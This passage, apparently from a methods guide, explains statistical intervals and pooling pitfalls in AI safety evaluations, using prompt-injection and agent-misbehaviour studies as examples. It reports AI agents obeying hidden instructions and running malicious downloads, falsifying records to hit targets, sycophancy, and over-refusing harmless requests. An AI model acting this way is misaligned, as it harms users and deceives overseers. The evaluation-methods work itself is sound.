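At each of the last two payload positions in the injection-depth study, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 0 of 20 runs. Among the runs that the study counted as encounters, the counts were 0/4 and 0/1. The Wilson upper limit for 0/20 is 16.1%, which applies to how often the attack works over all runs of tasks like these. The upper limits on how often the model obeys a payload it has seen are much higher, at 49.0% for 0/4 and 79.3% for 0/1.

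Counting undelivered runs therefore makes the interval narrower than the evidence justifies. In Scenario B, the extreme case, the 50 scheduled runs give an upper limit of 7.1%, although the instruction never reached the model. Another 950 runs with the same broken mailbox would lower the limit to 0.4%, and the evaluators would still know nothing about how the model responds. With the correct denominator, n = 0, the formula gives an upper limit of 100%, as it should for a cell with no evidence.

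### Other intervals for a zero count

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives to the Wilson interval. For 0/20 they give:

| Method | 95% interval for 0/20 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.1% to 16.1% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 11.7% |
| Rule of three | 0% to 15% |

When all 20 results are identical, the normal interval has zero width because it estimates the spread from the data. It would also have zero width at 0/1, which would imply that a single run can prove the model is safe.

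Clopper–Pearson uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. For a count of zero out of 20, its upper limit is the rate p at which that result would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, so (1 − p)^20 = 0.025. Its coverage never falls below 95%, but Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often far above 95%, which makes its intervals wider than necessary.

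A Bayesian interval combines the counts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which rates seemed plausible beforehand. The uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near the two ends. Both are meant to be neutral, but their upper limits for 0/20 differ by more than 4 percentage points. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses conflicts of this kind to argue for priors that contain real information. In a safety evaluation, that information might be the results of earlier models. Using it would narrow the interval, but the narrower interval would only be convincing to readers who accept that the new model resembles the old ones.

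Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 runs or fewer, but they consider the Jeffreys upper limit too low when the count is zero. Their modified Jeffreys interval replaces that limit with one equal to the Clopper–Pearson limit, 16.8%.

When an event occurs in none of n trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for its rate, which is easy to work out mentally. The rule requires n above 30, and for 0/1 it would give an impossible 300%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. The rule puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so its limit is slightly lower than those of the two-sided methods. For 0/50 it gives 6.0%, compared with 7.1% for both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson.

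The choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson limits matters for a zero count when there are only a few runs, but hardly matters at 20 or more. A model that obeys half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of producing 0/4. That is hardly rare enough to rule out a 50% rate, but the Wilson upper limit is 49.0%, which just excludes it. The Clopper–Pearson upper limits are 60.2% for 0/4 and 97.5% for 0/1. In a safety test, an upper limit that is too low is usually a more serious mistake than one that is too high, so there is a good case for using Clopper–Pearson for zero counts and Wilson elsewhere. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, does this. Evaluators should state the rule before they see the counts.

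### How often the intervals are right

The normal interval also fails when the true rate isn't close to zero. Brown and colleagues calculated its coverage exactly for many combinations of n and p and found that it varies erratically. With 100 runs, it covers a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of experiments but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%. Adding runs doesn't reliably improve coverage. For a true rate of 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 runs and 91.9% with 40.

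"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives an example for the Wald interval with a true rate of 0.5%. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 runs and 79.2% with 592. It drops because of the interval calculated when exactly one run is unsafe, which happens about 15% of the time. That interval just reaches 0.5% with 591 runs and stops just short of it with 592.

The Wilson interval is much steadier, but its coverage drops when the true rate is very close to 0% or 100%. In large samples, coverage can fall to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.18/n, which is roughly 0.35% for 50 runs. At that rate, most experiments have no unsafe runs, and the interval contains the true rate. When one run is unsafe, the lower limit is just above the true rate, so the interval misses it. This error makes a very safe model look slightly worse than it is, which is more tolerable in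 a safety test than making it look safer.

### The normal interval in AI evaluation

Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, noted in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI developers usually published scores without error bars. He advised them to report the standard error and calculate a normal interval, which is the score ± 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection, so that the score measures a skill rather than performance on those particular questions.

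Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that many evaluations are too small for this advice. They simulated evaluations with known true rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated these 80,000 simulated evaluations five times with different random seeds.

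With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to 95%. In real data from a tool-use test with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended past 100% and others had zero width.

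The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is an average over all true rates, and it is larger near zero, where safety rates cluster. If a model has a true unsafe rate of 1% and a cell has 50 runs, the chance of seeing no unsafe runs is about 60%. When that happens, the normal interval is a single point at zero and misses the true rate. Its coverage is therefore only about 40%, compared with about 91% for the Wilson interval.

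The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller recommends the theorem for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works for thousands. They name no threshold because it is hard to tell in advance whether a test is large enough, and they argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse for large samples. For a single cell with a few dozen runs, their argument seems decisive. It doesn't affect Miller's advice on related questions and on comparing models, which addresses problems a better formula for one proportion can't solve.

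### Repeated runs of the same prompt

The Wilson formula assumes the runs are independent. This is usually reasonable if evaluators run a single fixed scenario 50 times, each time in a fresh environment, and the interval then describes the model's rate in that scenario. The interval can mislead when evaluators want to generalize beyond something the runs share, such as the scenario.

Suppose the evaluators write ten versions of the user's request for Scenario C and run each one five times, with the instruction delivered every time. None of the 50 runs is unsafe, so the Wilson upper limit is 7.1%. The evaluators want to apply this limit to other requests a user might make. But if the model's behavior varies between wordings and stays consistent across runs of the same wording, five runs of one wording provide less information than one run of each of five wordings.

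Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0 the prompt makes no difference, and at ρ = 1 all runs of a prompt end the same way. With m runs per prompt, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in 1965. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 50 runs act like about 17, and the upper limit rises from 7.1% to about 18.7%. Other correlations give:

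| Correlation within a prompt | Design effect | Effective runs | Upper limit for 0/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 7.1% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 25 | 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 16.7 | 18.7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 12.5 | 23.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 27.8% |

For ordinary rates, an interval widens by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 3 makes it about 1.7 times as wide. The interval for a zero count widens more, to about 2.6 times its original width in this example, because its upper limit is nearly proportional to 1/n.

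Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent runs is a rough approximation. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own unsafe rate and the rates follow a specified distribution, is more rigorous. With ten prompts, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, this model gives a Clopper–Pearson-style upper limit of about 15.3% for 0/50. The quick correction therefore gives a limit that is too high here, but closer than 7.1%.

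Both corrections need a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a cell with no unsafe runs. When all 50 outcomes are the same, there is no variation to split into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. The 0.5 in this example is an assumption. Evaluators must take the value from elsewhere or show the limit for several values, as in the table.

### How strong the correlation can be

Several recent studies have measured it, though none in a safety test. *Who Gets Named* ran each prompt 20 times. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests advice on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions generated from each of its rules.

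| Study | What the results share | Correlation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Gets Named* | A prompt | 0.26 | 2,400 runs act like 407 |
| Zhou, Wen and colleagues | A programming problem | 0.74 (median) | Intervals should be about twice as wide |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | A maintenance rule | 0.90 (mean) | All the questions together act like about 130 |

Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when each prompt is repeated many times. The correlation in *Who Gets Named* is the lowest of the three, but with 20 runs per prompt it gives a design effect of 5.9.

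The correct interval also depends on what the evaluators want to know. Zhou, Wen and colleagues compared the Wilson interval for a model's 495 runs under one prompt, five on each of 99 problems, with intervals suited to two questions. The Wilson interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for estimating the rate on those 99 problems alone. Models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so rerunning the same list would give nearly the same score. Similarly, the limit of 7.1% for the office assistant is probably too high if its evaluators care only about their ten wordings, and it is too low if they care about other wordings.

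Adding more repeats helps little. Zhou, Wen and colleagues estimate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model, compared with running each problem once. Running fifty wordings once each would give the office assistant's evaluators 50 effective runs, from the same number of runs that now gives them 17. But a team that runs every prompt only once can't measure ρ or tell how consistent the model is on any prompt, so it makes sense to repeat a subset of prompts two or three times.

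### Prompts built from the same source

Different prompts can also be related, because evaluators often write one scenario and produce variants by changing the names, the file type or the wording of the attack.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates used to generate school mathematics problems affects precision. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score across random draws of problems was 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals do not account for the templates, so they stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

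The usual remedy is to treat each template as a unit, either by resampling whole templates or by using the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends. On one reading test, Miller found that clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. Both methods need a reasonable number of units. With ten templates, resampling whole templates raised Qiu's coverage only to 85%. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group had the right coverage.

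Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation, ρ, from other data. When the problems came from few templates, intervals that were widened using ρ from a separate pilot covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects, public results from ten earlier systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary, and results from three predicted it nearly as well. Safety evaluators could use results from earlier models in the same way, especially for zero counts. However, the correlation differed between systems, and a model that almost never misbehaves may not resemble one that often does.

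Safety papers don't always adjust their intervals for correlation between runs. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that manage computer networks. With the best defence, the agents took no unsafe actions in 240 attack runs, and the paper reports a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%. The 240 runs are 80 scenarios, each run once with each of three models. If the three models' results in each scenario were perfectly correlated, the 240 runs would count as 80, and the upper limit would be 4.6%.

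Neither figure reflects the main uncertainty. The defence is a fixed program that blocks high-impact changes unless a trusted record approves them. The attacks had no such approval, so rerunning them would presumably give zero again. We still don't know whether the approval records would be reliable in a real network or whether attackers would find a route the program doesn't check, and no interval calculated from these 240 runs can measure that.

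Adaptive attacks raise a similar counting problem. If an expert sends a model 100 messages and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Treating the messages as 100 trials with no successes (0/100) would give an interval that is far too narrow.

### What else the interval leaves out

The numerator and denominator also have to count the same thing. Kaur gives an example from the report Anthropic published with Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts had at least one response the grader judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 4/328, 0.33% to 3.09%, is for the share of prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate an interval for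 the rate per response.

Errored runs add uncertainty that the Wilson formula does not cover. For Scenario C, the worst-case bounds on the all-run rate were 6/50 and 16/50. The Wilson interval for 6/50 starts at 5.6%, and the one for 16/50 ends at 45.8%. A cautious range that allows for both chance and the unknown outcomes is therefore 5.6% to 45.8%, much wider than the 5.6% to 23.8% for 6/50 alone.

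The formula also assumes that every verdict is correct. Suppose a model never does anything unsafe, but the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe runs. In 1,000 runs, the grader would flag around 50, and the Wilson interval would be 3.8% to 6.5%. More runs would narrow the interval around 5%, although the true rate is 0. To correct for this, evaluators need a sample of runs that people have checked by hand, including some that the grader marked safe.

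The interval for Scenario A describes one email with one hidden instruction. It doesn't apply to other emails, let alone to everything users will ask of the assistant. Kaur points out more generally that zero harmful results on test prompts put no upper limit on the rate in actual use unless there is reason to think the test prompts resemble users' prompts. All the harm could come from a type of request that is common among users but almost absent from the test.

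### Many cells, and comparing two of them

If each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, about five intervals in a table of 100 cells will miss it. Even the 12 cells in the small example at the start have a 46% chance of at least one miss if the cells are independent.

This matters less to a reader with one cell in mind than when someone searches the table for the highest rate and puts it in a headline, because chance helped make that rate the highest. One conservative remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error by the number of cells. For 12 cells, z rises from 1.96 to about 2.87, and the interval for Scenario C widens from 9.5%–37.3% to 6.8%–46.1%.

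Comparing two cells requires an interval for the difference between their rates. Suppose two models each complete 30 runs of a scenario that always delivers the instruction, and one is unsafe in 6 runs and the other in 14. Their Wilson intervals are 9.5% to 37.3% and 30.2% to 63.9%, which overlap. Overlap is a poor test of whether the models are equally safe, because both true rates would lie in the shared range only if chance had lowered one observed rate and raised the other. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that only just touch are already strong evidence of a difference.

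Bowyer and colleagues mention a method by the statistician Robert Newcombe that builds the interval for a difference from two Wilson intervals. Let p̂₁ be the higher observed rate, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and p̂₂ the lower one, with limits l₂ and u₂. The limits for the difference are

lower: (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper: (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²).

The observed difference here is 26.7 points, and the interval runs from 2.8 to 46.8 points. The interval excludes zero, which suggests that the models differ, but it is too wide to estimate the size of the difference precisely. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval, which they calculate by drawing thousands of plausible rates for each model and taking the differences.

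When two models face the same prompts, evaluators can compare them more precisely by averaging the differences on each prompt, because the difficulty shared by both models cancels out. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models' scores on the same questions, which is enough to narrow the interval noticeably. Pairing the runs within a single cell doesn't help, because one model's seventh run has no special connection to another's seventh run.

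Shared prompts also change the correction for repeated runs. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered every prompt, so differences between prompts affected all the models and largely canceled out in the comparison. The interval for each model's own rate needed to be widened by the design effect, but widening the interval for the difference between models in the same way would have been a mistake.

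## What pooling scenarios does to a rate

A table with an interval for every cell is hard to quote, so most evaluations also report a single rate for the whole test, usually a pooled one. The pooled rate for the office assistant's completed runs was 52/136, or 38.2%, which combined rates of 95.8% in Scenario A, 0% in B and 15% in C.

### Run counts act as weights

A pooled rate is a weighted average of the scenario rates. If scenario i has n_i of the N runs and an unsafe rate r_i, then

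pooled rate = Σ (n_i/N) × r_i.

A pooled rate weights each scenario by its share of the completed runs. Scenarios A and B have 48 completed runs each, so pooling those two gives each a weight of one half, and the pooled rate is 46/96, or 47.9%. If the evaluators ran B four times as often and the same share of runs completed, B would have 192 completed runs and the pooled rate would fall to 46/240, or 19.2%, even though the model behaved exactly as before. A team that wanted a safer-looking result could get one by scheduling more runs of the broken scenario.

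Weights in published studies are often just as accidental. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks of different sizes: 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 800 about social bias (BBQ), 500 prompts that test whether a model refuses only what it should (XSTest and OR-Bench), and 500 that test for sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that organise calls to a model. One of them, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer them separately and combine the answers.

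Map-reduce lowered the pooled safety rate by 7.3 percentage points. It lowered the TruthfulQA rate by 19.3 points and the BBQ rate by about 8, but raised the sycophancy rate by only 0.4 and the refusal rate by 8.4. The refusal rate counts correct decisions to refuse or answer. TruthfulQA affects the pooled rate most because it has the most questions. If the four benchmarks were weighted equally, the drop would be a little under 5 points. Gringras treats the separate benchmark results as primary and the pooled rate as a summary index.

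The mix of topics also affects a pooled rate. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) has 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patient records. Nineteen of the 40 are about healthcare and clinical trials, so that field has almost half the weight in each model's overall rate.

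### Three standard errors for one average

The 95% Wilson interval for 52/136 is 30.5% to 46.6%. It contains none of the three scenario rates, nor C's 20% rate among delivered runs. The interval is calculated correctly, but it describes an evaluation in which each run's scenario is drawn at random, with a 35% chance of A, a 35% chance of B and a 29% chance of C. The number of runs from A would then vary by chance, whereas the real evaluators scheduled 50 runs of each scenario.

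A simpler example separates the possible meanings. Suppose a model is unsafe in all 50 runs of one scenario and in none of the 50 runs of another. The average is 50%, and its standard error depends on what the average is supposed to describe:

| What the 50% describes | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These two scenarios | Variation within each scenario only | 0 points |
| Runs that each pick one of the two at random | √(0.5 × 0.5/100) | 5 points |
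| A wider population of scenarios | Standard deviation of the two rates (70.7 points) ÷ √2 | 50 points |

The first figure comes from the formula for a weighted average of separate scenarios,

√(Σ w_i² × r_i(1 − r_i)/n_i),

where w_i is the weight of scenario i. Each r_i(1 − r_i) is zero here because every run of a scenario ended the same way. (The true rates might be slightly below 100% and above 0%, so an honest interval would still have some width.)

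The second figure is too large for the first purpose and far too small for the third. The variance in the pooled formula has two parts:

r̄(1 − r̄) = Σ w_i r_i(1 − r_i) + Σ w_i (r_i − r̄)²,

where r̄ is the pooled rate. The first part is chance variation within scenarios and the second is the difference between scenarios. In this example the first part is zero, so all of the pooled standard error comes from the difference between scenarios. The formula treats that difference as chance and divides it by 100 runs, although the sample contains only two scenarios. With a standard error of 50 points, two scenarios say next to nothing about a wider population.

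For the office assistant, the three standard errors are 1.9, 4.2 and about 30 points. The Wilson interval roughly corresponds to the middle one, which is probably the least useful. The average is more precise for these three scenarios than the interval suggests, but it gives almost no information about office work in general.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap in tests of ability. NIST, which published the report, notes that, as a result, two models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions while the evidence that they differ on similar questions remains weak.

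Li, Fung and colleagues chose the wider population. They ran 40 scenarios in two versions each, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs. They calculated the Clopper–Pearson upper limit from the 40 scenarios instead of the 80 runs, which gives 8.8% instead of 4.5%. They also resampled whole scenarios to get intervals for the other models.

### Uninformative scenarios shrink differences

Suppose two models are each tested on three scenarios, with 50 runs per scenario. Both are unsafe in every run of the first scenario and in none of the second. In the third, one model is unsafe in 10 runs (20%) and the other in 25 (50%), a difference of 30 percentage points. The pooled rates are 60/150 (40%) and 75/150 (50%). Pooling reduces the difference to 10 points and the ratio between the two rates from 2.5 to 1.25.

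Pooling can also make the difference look statistically insignificant. Newcombe's interval runs from 11.3 to 46.0 points for the third scenario, but from −1.2 to 20.9 points for the pooled counts, which includes zero. The pooled interval is too wide because its formula counts the spread between the three scenarios as noise. The formula for separate scenarios gives the 10-point difference a standard error of 3 points, so the evidence is as strong as before pooling. But even with that formula, the reported difference is 10 points, while the only informative scenario shows 30.

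The results from Li, Fung and colleagues include a milder case. Overall, GPT-5.5 broke rules in 21.2% of runs and the open model gpt-oss-20b in 28.8%, a gap of 7.5 points. One version of each scenario told the agent to reach the target, and the other only described the target as desirable. When the prompt demanded the target, GPT-5.5 broke rules in 17.5% of runs and gpt-oss-20b in 35.0%. When it did not, the rates were 25.0% and 22.5%, a difference of one run out of 40. The pooled gap averages a 17.5-point gap and a 2.5-point gap in the opposite direction.

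*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests a defence against malicious instructions, handles scenarios of this kind sensibly. It keeps the benchmarks separate, and its main table gives the attack success rate for the worst group of attacks on each one. Its count of how often the defence had the lowest rate leaves out two comparisons in which the undefended agent already had a rate of zero. A further experiment switched the three parts of the defence on and off in all eight combinations. On two benchmarks the attacks failed under every combination, including the one with no defence, and the paper states that these results "identify no layer". Adding those zeros to a pooled rate would have made each part of the defence look less effective than it was.

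Zeros can also inflate a comparison if they fall unevenly between the groups. In *False Floors* (2026), attack success in runs without a defence differed by a factor of 170 between runs in which the model flagged the attack and runs in which it did not. Including the defended runs, in which no attack succeeded, raises the factor to 360. If these are ratios of success rates, the factor rose because the defended runs enlarged one group proportionally more than the other. Adding zeros to both groups in proportion to their size would have left it unchanged. As the paper points out, the larger figure measures the defences and not the flag.

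### How pooling can reverse a comparison

Pooling is more dangerous when two models have different mixes of runs. Here X is safer than Y in both scenarios:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Pooled | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 81/90 = 90% | 1/10 = 10% | 82/100 = 82% | 50% |
| Y | 19/20 = 95% | 12/80 = 15% | 31/100 = 31% | 55% |

The pooled rates make X look more than twice as dangerous as Y because most of X's runs come from Scenario 1, where both models nearly always misbehave, while most of Y's come from Scenario 2. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The imbalance could arise if the evaluators scheduled 90 runs in each cell and then excluded 80 of X's runs in Scenario 2, 70 of Y's in Scenario 1 and 10 of Y's in Scenario 2.

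Those exclusions are extreme, but much smaller ones can also reverse the order. At these rates, it reverses once Scenario 1's share of the runs is more than 6.25 percentage points higher for X than for Y. If each model had 50 runs per scenario, excluding 12 of Y's runs in Scenario 1 would be enough.

If both models have the same weights, the difference between their pooled rates is

Σ w_i × (x_i − y_i),

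where x_i and y_i are the two models' rates in scenario i. If X is lower in every scenario, every term is negative, so pooling can't reverse the order. The all-run rate has this protection whenever both models have the same schedule. Rates over completed or delivered runs can lose it, because models crash and miss the payload at different rates in different scenarios. In AgentS4D, for example, the share of runs left out of the narrower rate ranged from 4% to 20% depending on where the payload was.

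Pooling reverses the order of two models in Gringras's study. The analysis keeps 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. Most of the 2,696 exclusions were made because the provider had answered all 2,000 of Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy prompts with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without those responses, Gemini's pooled safety rate for direct answers is 89.6%, the highest of the six models, and Claude Opus 4.6 is second with 85.2%. But Opus's rate still includes sycophancy, the benchmark with the lowest scores. Excluding it for Opus too raises that rate to about 94%, well above Gemini's. The exclusion was right, and the paper states that Gemini's figure covers only three benchmarks, but a reader who compares the two pooled rates will rank the models wrongly.

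Excluding a small share of responses can change the direction of an effect, even within one model. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the software couldn't read 1.0% of Gemini's direct answers and 3.4% of its answers through ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct lowers Gemini's safety rate by 1.6 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe, but raises it by 0.6 points if they are left out.

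Missing cells can distort more complex statistics too. *False Floors* crossed five attack templates with six models, but 9 of the 30 combinations have no data. The choice of template seems to account for 34% of the variation in the full grid, but 4.5% in the part with no gaps, which covers only three models. The paper keeps its conclusion that templates matter but withdraws its estimate of how much.

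### Rankings that depend on the benchmark

Even with complete data, a single ranking can conceal disagreement between scenarios. These are Gringras's results for direct answers from the five models that have data on all four benchmarks. The refusal figures are approximate and follow from the study's combined rates. High numbers are good in this table:

| Model | All four benchmarks | Sycophancy | Refusal |
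|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 49.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 32.2% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 11.0% | 82% |

Opus ranks first on both benchmarks, but the order of the other four models is reversed from one to the other. Llama 4 agreed with the user's opinion far more often than the others, but it was second best at deciding what to refuse. GPT-5.2 was second on sycophancy and last on refusal, where it turned down many harmless requests. Some of the gaps are small, such as the one between DeepSeek and Mistral on sycophancy, but the contrast between GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 is far too large to be chance. The first column doesn't show this contrast, only a 6-point gap between the two models.

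An earlier dashboard for the project, also titled *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), claimed that rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". Opus's position in the revised data shows that this was too strong, but the revised paper's breakdown of the variation between responses supports a more moderate version. The benchmark accounts for 15.1% of the variation, the model for 1.5% and the scaffold for 0.5%. The large benchmark share doesn't by itself imply that rankings change, since a benchmark that is equally hard for every model leaves their order the same. Particular combinations of model and benchmark account for 1.9%, which is more telling because it is larger than the model share.

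Averages over models can hide just as much. Under map-reduce, Opus's sycophancy score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same questions, but the pooled score changed by only 0.4 points.

Gringras also estimated how well a model's overall score would generalize to other benchmarks and scaffolds. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), the estimate is 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. The interval is wide partly because the calculation uses only five models, so the estimate doesn't show that overall scores are worthless, but it does support Gringras's conclusion that a single composite score is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to release a model.

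### Published averages that look different when split

The scenarios also differ in what is at stake in an example from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Technical Blog* (2025) describes tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with five malicious tasks hidden in material that the agent reads. The average attack success rate was 57%, but the rate was much higher for some tasks and much lower for others.

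One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program. The second had a high success rate and could enable further attacks. Attempts to steal large amounts of the user's data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against dismissing them for that reason, since a single success would do so much damage. An average that counts the harmless email and the data theft equally is hard to interpret as a measure of risk.

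*AM-Bench* (2026) reports a similar spread for newer models. It tests ten models on 35 scenarios that give an agent both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1% of cases on average and in 84.6% under the worst condition. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses, so a company can't use the average to decide which situations to keep a given model away from. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was close to zero under every condition, and for a model like that, averaging loses almost no information.

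Averaging can also hide an effect completely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. It found no sign of this when all questions were pooled. But among questions whose text left the answer open, bias became significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper describes this as Simpson's paradox, though it is closer to the dilution described above, because the effect vanishes in the average rather than reversing.

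### Planning a study from a pooled rate

Pooled rates also mislead evaluators who use them to choose the size of the next study. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that make clinical decisions. Fairness audits of such agents change a patient's described ethnicity or sex and count how often the decision changes. But an agent may also decide differently when nothing has changed, so they first measured how often that happens. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each, recorded six yes-or-no decisions and compared every pair of runs.

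The main model gave different answers in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of the disagreement there may come from a vague question.

These rates matter for planning because the test they recommend for the direction of an effect uses only discordant pairs, meaning cases in which the two versions of the patient get different decisions. They aimed for 25 such pairs as an illustration. If a fraction π of pairs is discordant when the description has no effect, an audit needs 25/π cases to expect 25 of them:

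| Rate used for planning | Disagreement | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% | 140 |
| Pooled | 8.7% | 289 |
| Intensive care | 2.2% | 1,125 |

An audit of 289 cases would yield, on average, only about six discordant pairs for intensive care, a quarter of the target, even though intensive care may be the decision with the most serious consequences. It would yield about 52 for caution with controlled drugs, twice the target.

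Each of the six decisions already contributed 720 comparisons, so weighting them equally would not have helped. The number of cases needed depends on 1/π, so halving the disagreement doubles the size of the study, and a size calculated from an average rate can be far too small for the rarest outcomes. The estimate of 1,125 is rough, because with 16 cases the interval for intensive care includes zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues advise reporting each decision separately.

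### When one number is reasonable

Pooling can be the right choice when readers need a single number. If the scenarios are minor variations on one situation and the model's true rate is the same in all of them, pooling uses the data most efficiently. Evaluators can check whether the separate rates differ by more than chance would explain. Pooling also works when the runs are a random sample of real use, because the run counts then reflect how often each situation occurs. In most safety tests, the run counts instead depend on budgets, crashes and how many prompts someone had time to write.

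The simplest alternative is to average the scenario rates with equal weights. For A and B this gives 47.9% however often the evaluators run B. It suits a fixed set of scenarios that the evaluators chose to be equally important, such as one for each type of attack. But a scenario with five runs counts as much as one with 500, so a few noisy scenarios can dominate the uncertainty. The average also still depends on an arbitrary choice, which is now the number of scenarios instead of the number of runs. Healthcare accounts for 19 of the 40 scenarios from Li, Fung and colleagues, so it would still get almost half the weight.

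*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) avoids the first drawback by scheduling 300 runs for each of its two scenarios, simulated murder and leaking data. Its overall misalignment rate is the mean of the two scenarios' rates, which equals the pooled rate because the run counts are equal. If any call to the model-based grader fails, the software produces no overall rate, so missing verdicts can't shift the balance between scenarios unnoticed.

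Weighting scenarios by expected use gives a better estimate of how often harm will occur in a particular product. Suppose a company's records show that 70% of the outside text its assistant reads is in emails like the one in Scenario A, 25% in shared documents as in C, and 5% in attachments as in B. A and C contribute 0.70 × 95.8% + 0.25 × 15%, or 70.8 percentage points, to the overall rate. That is almost twice the pooled 38.2%.

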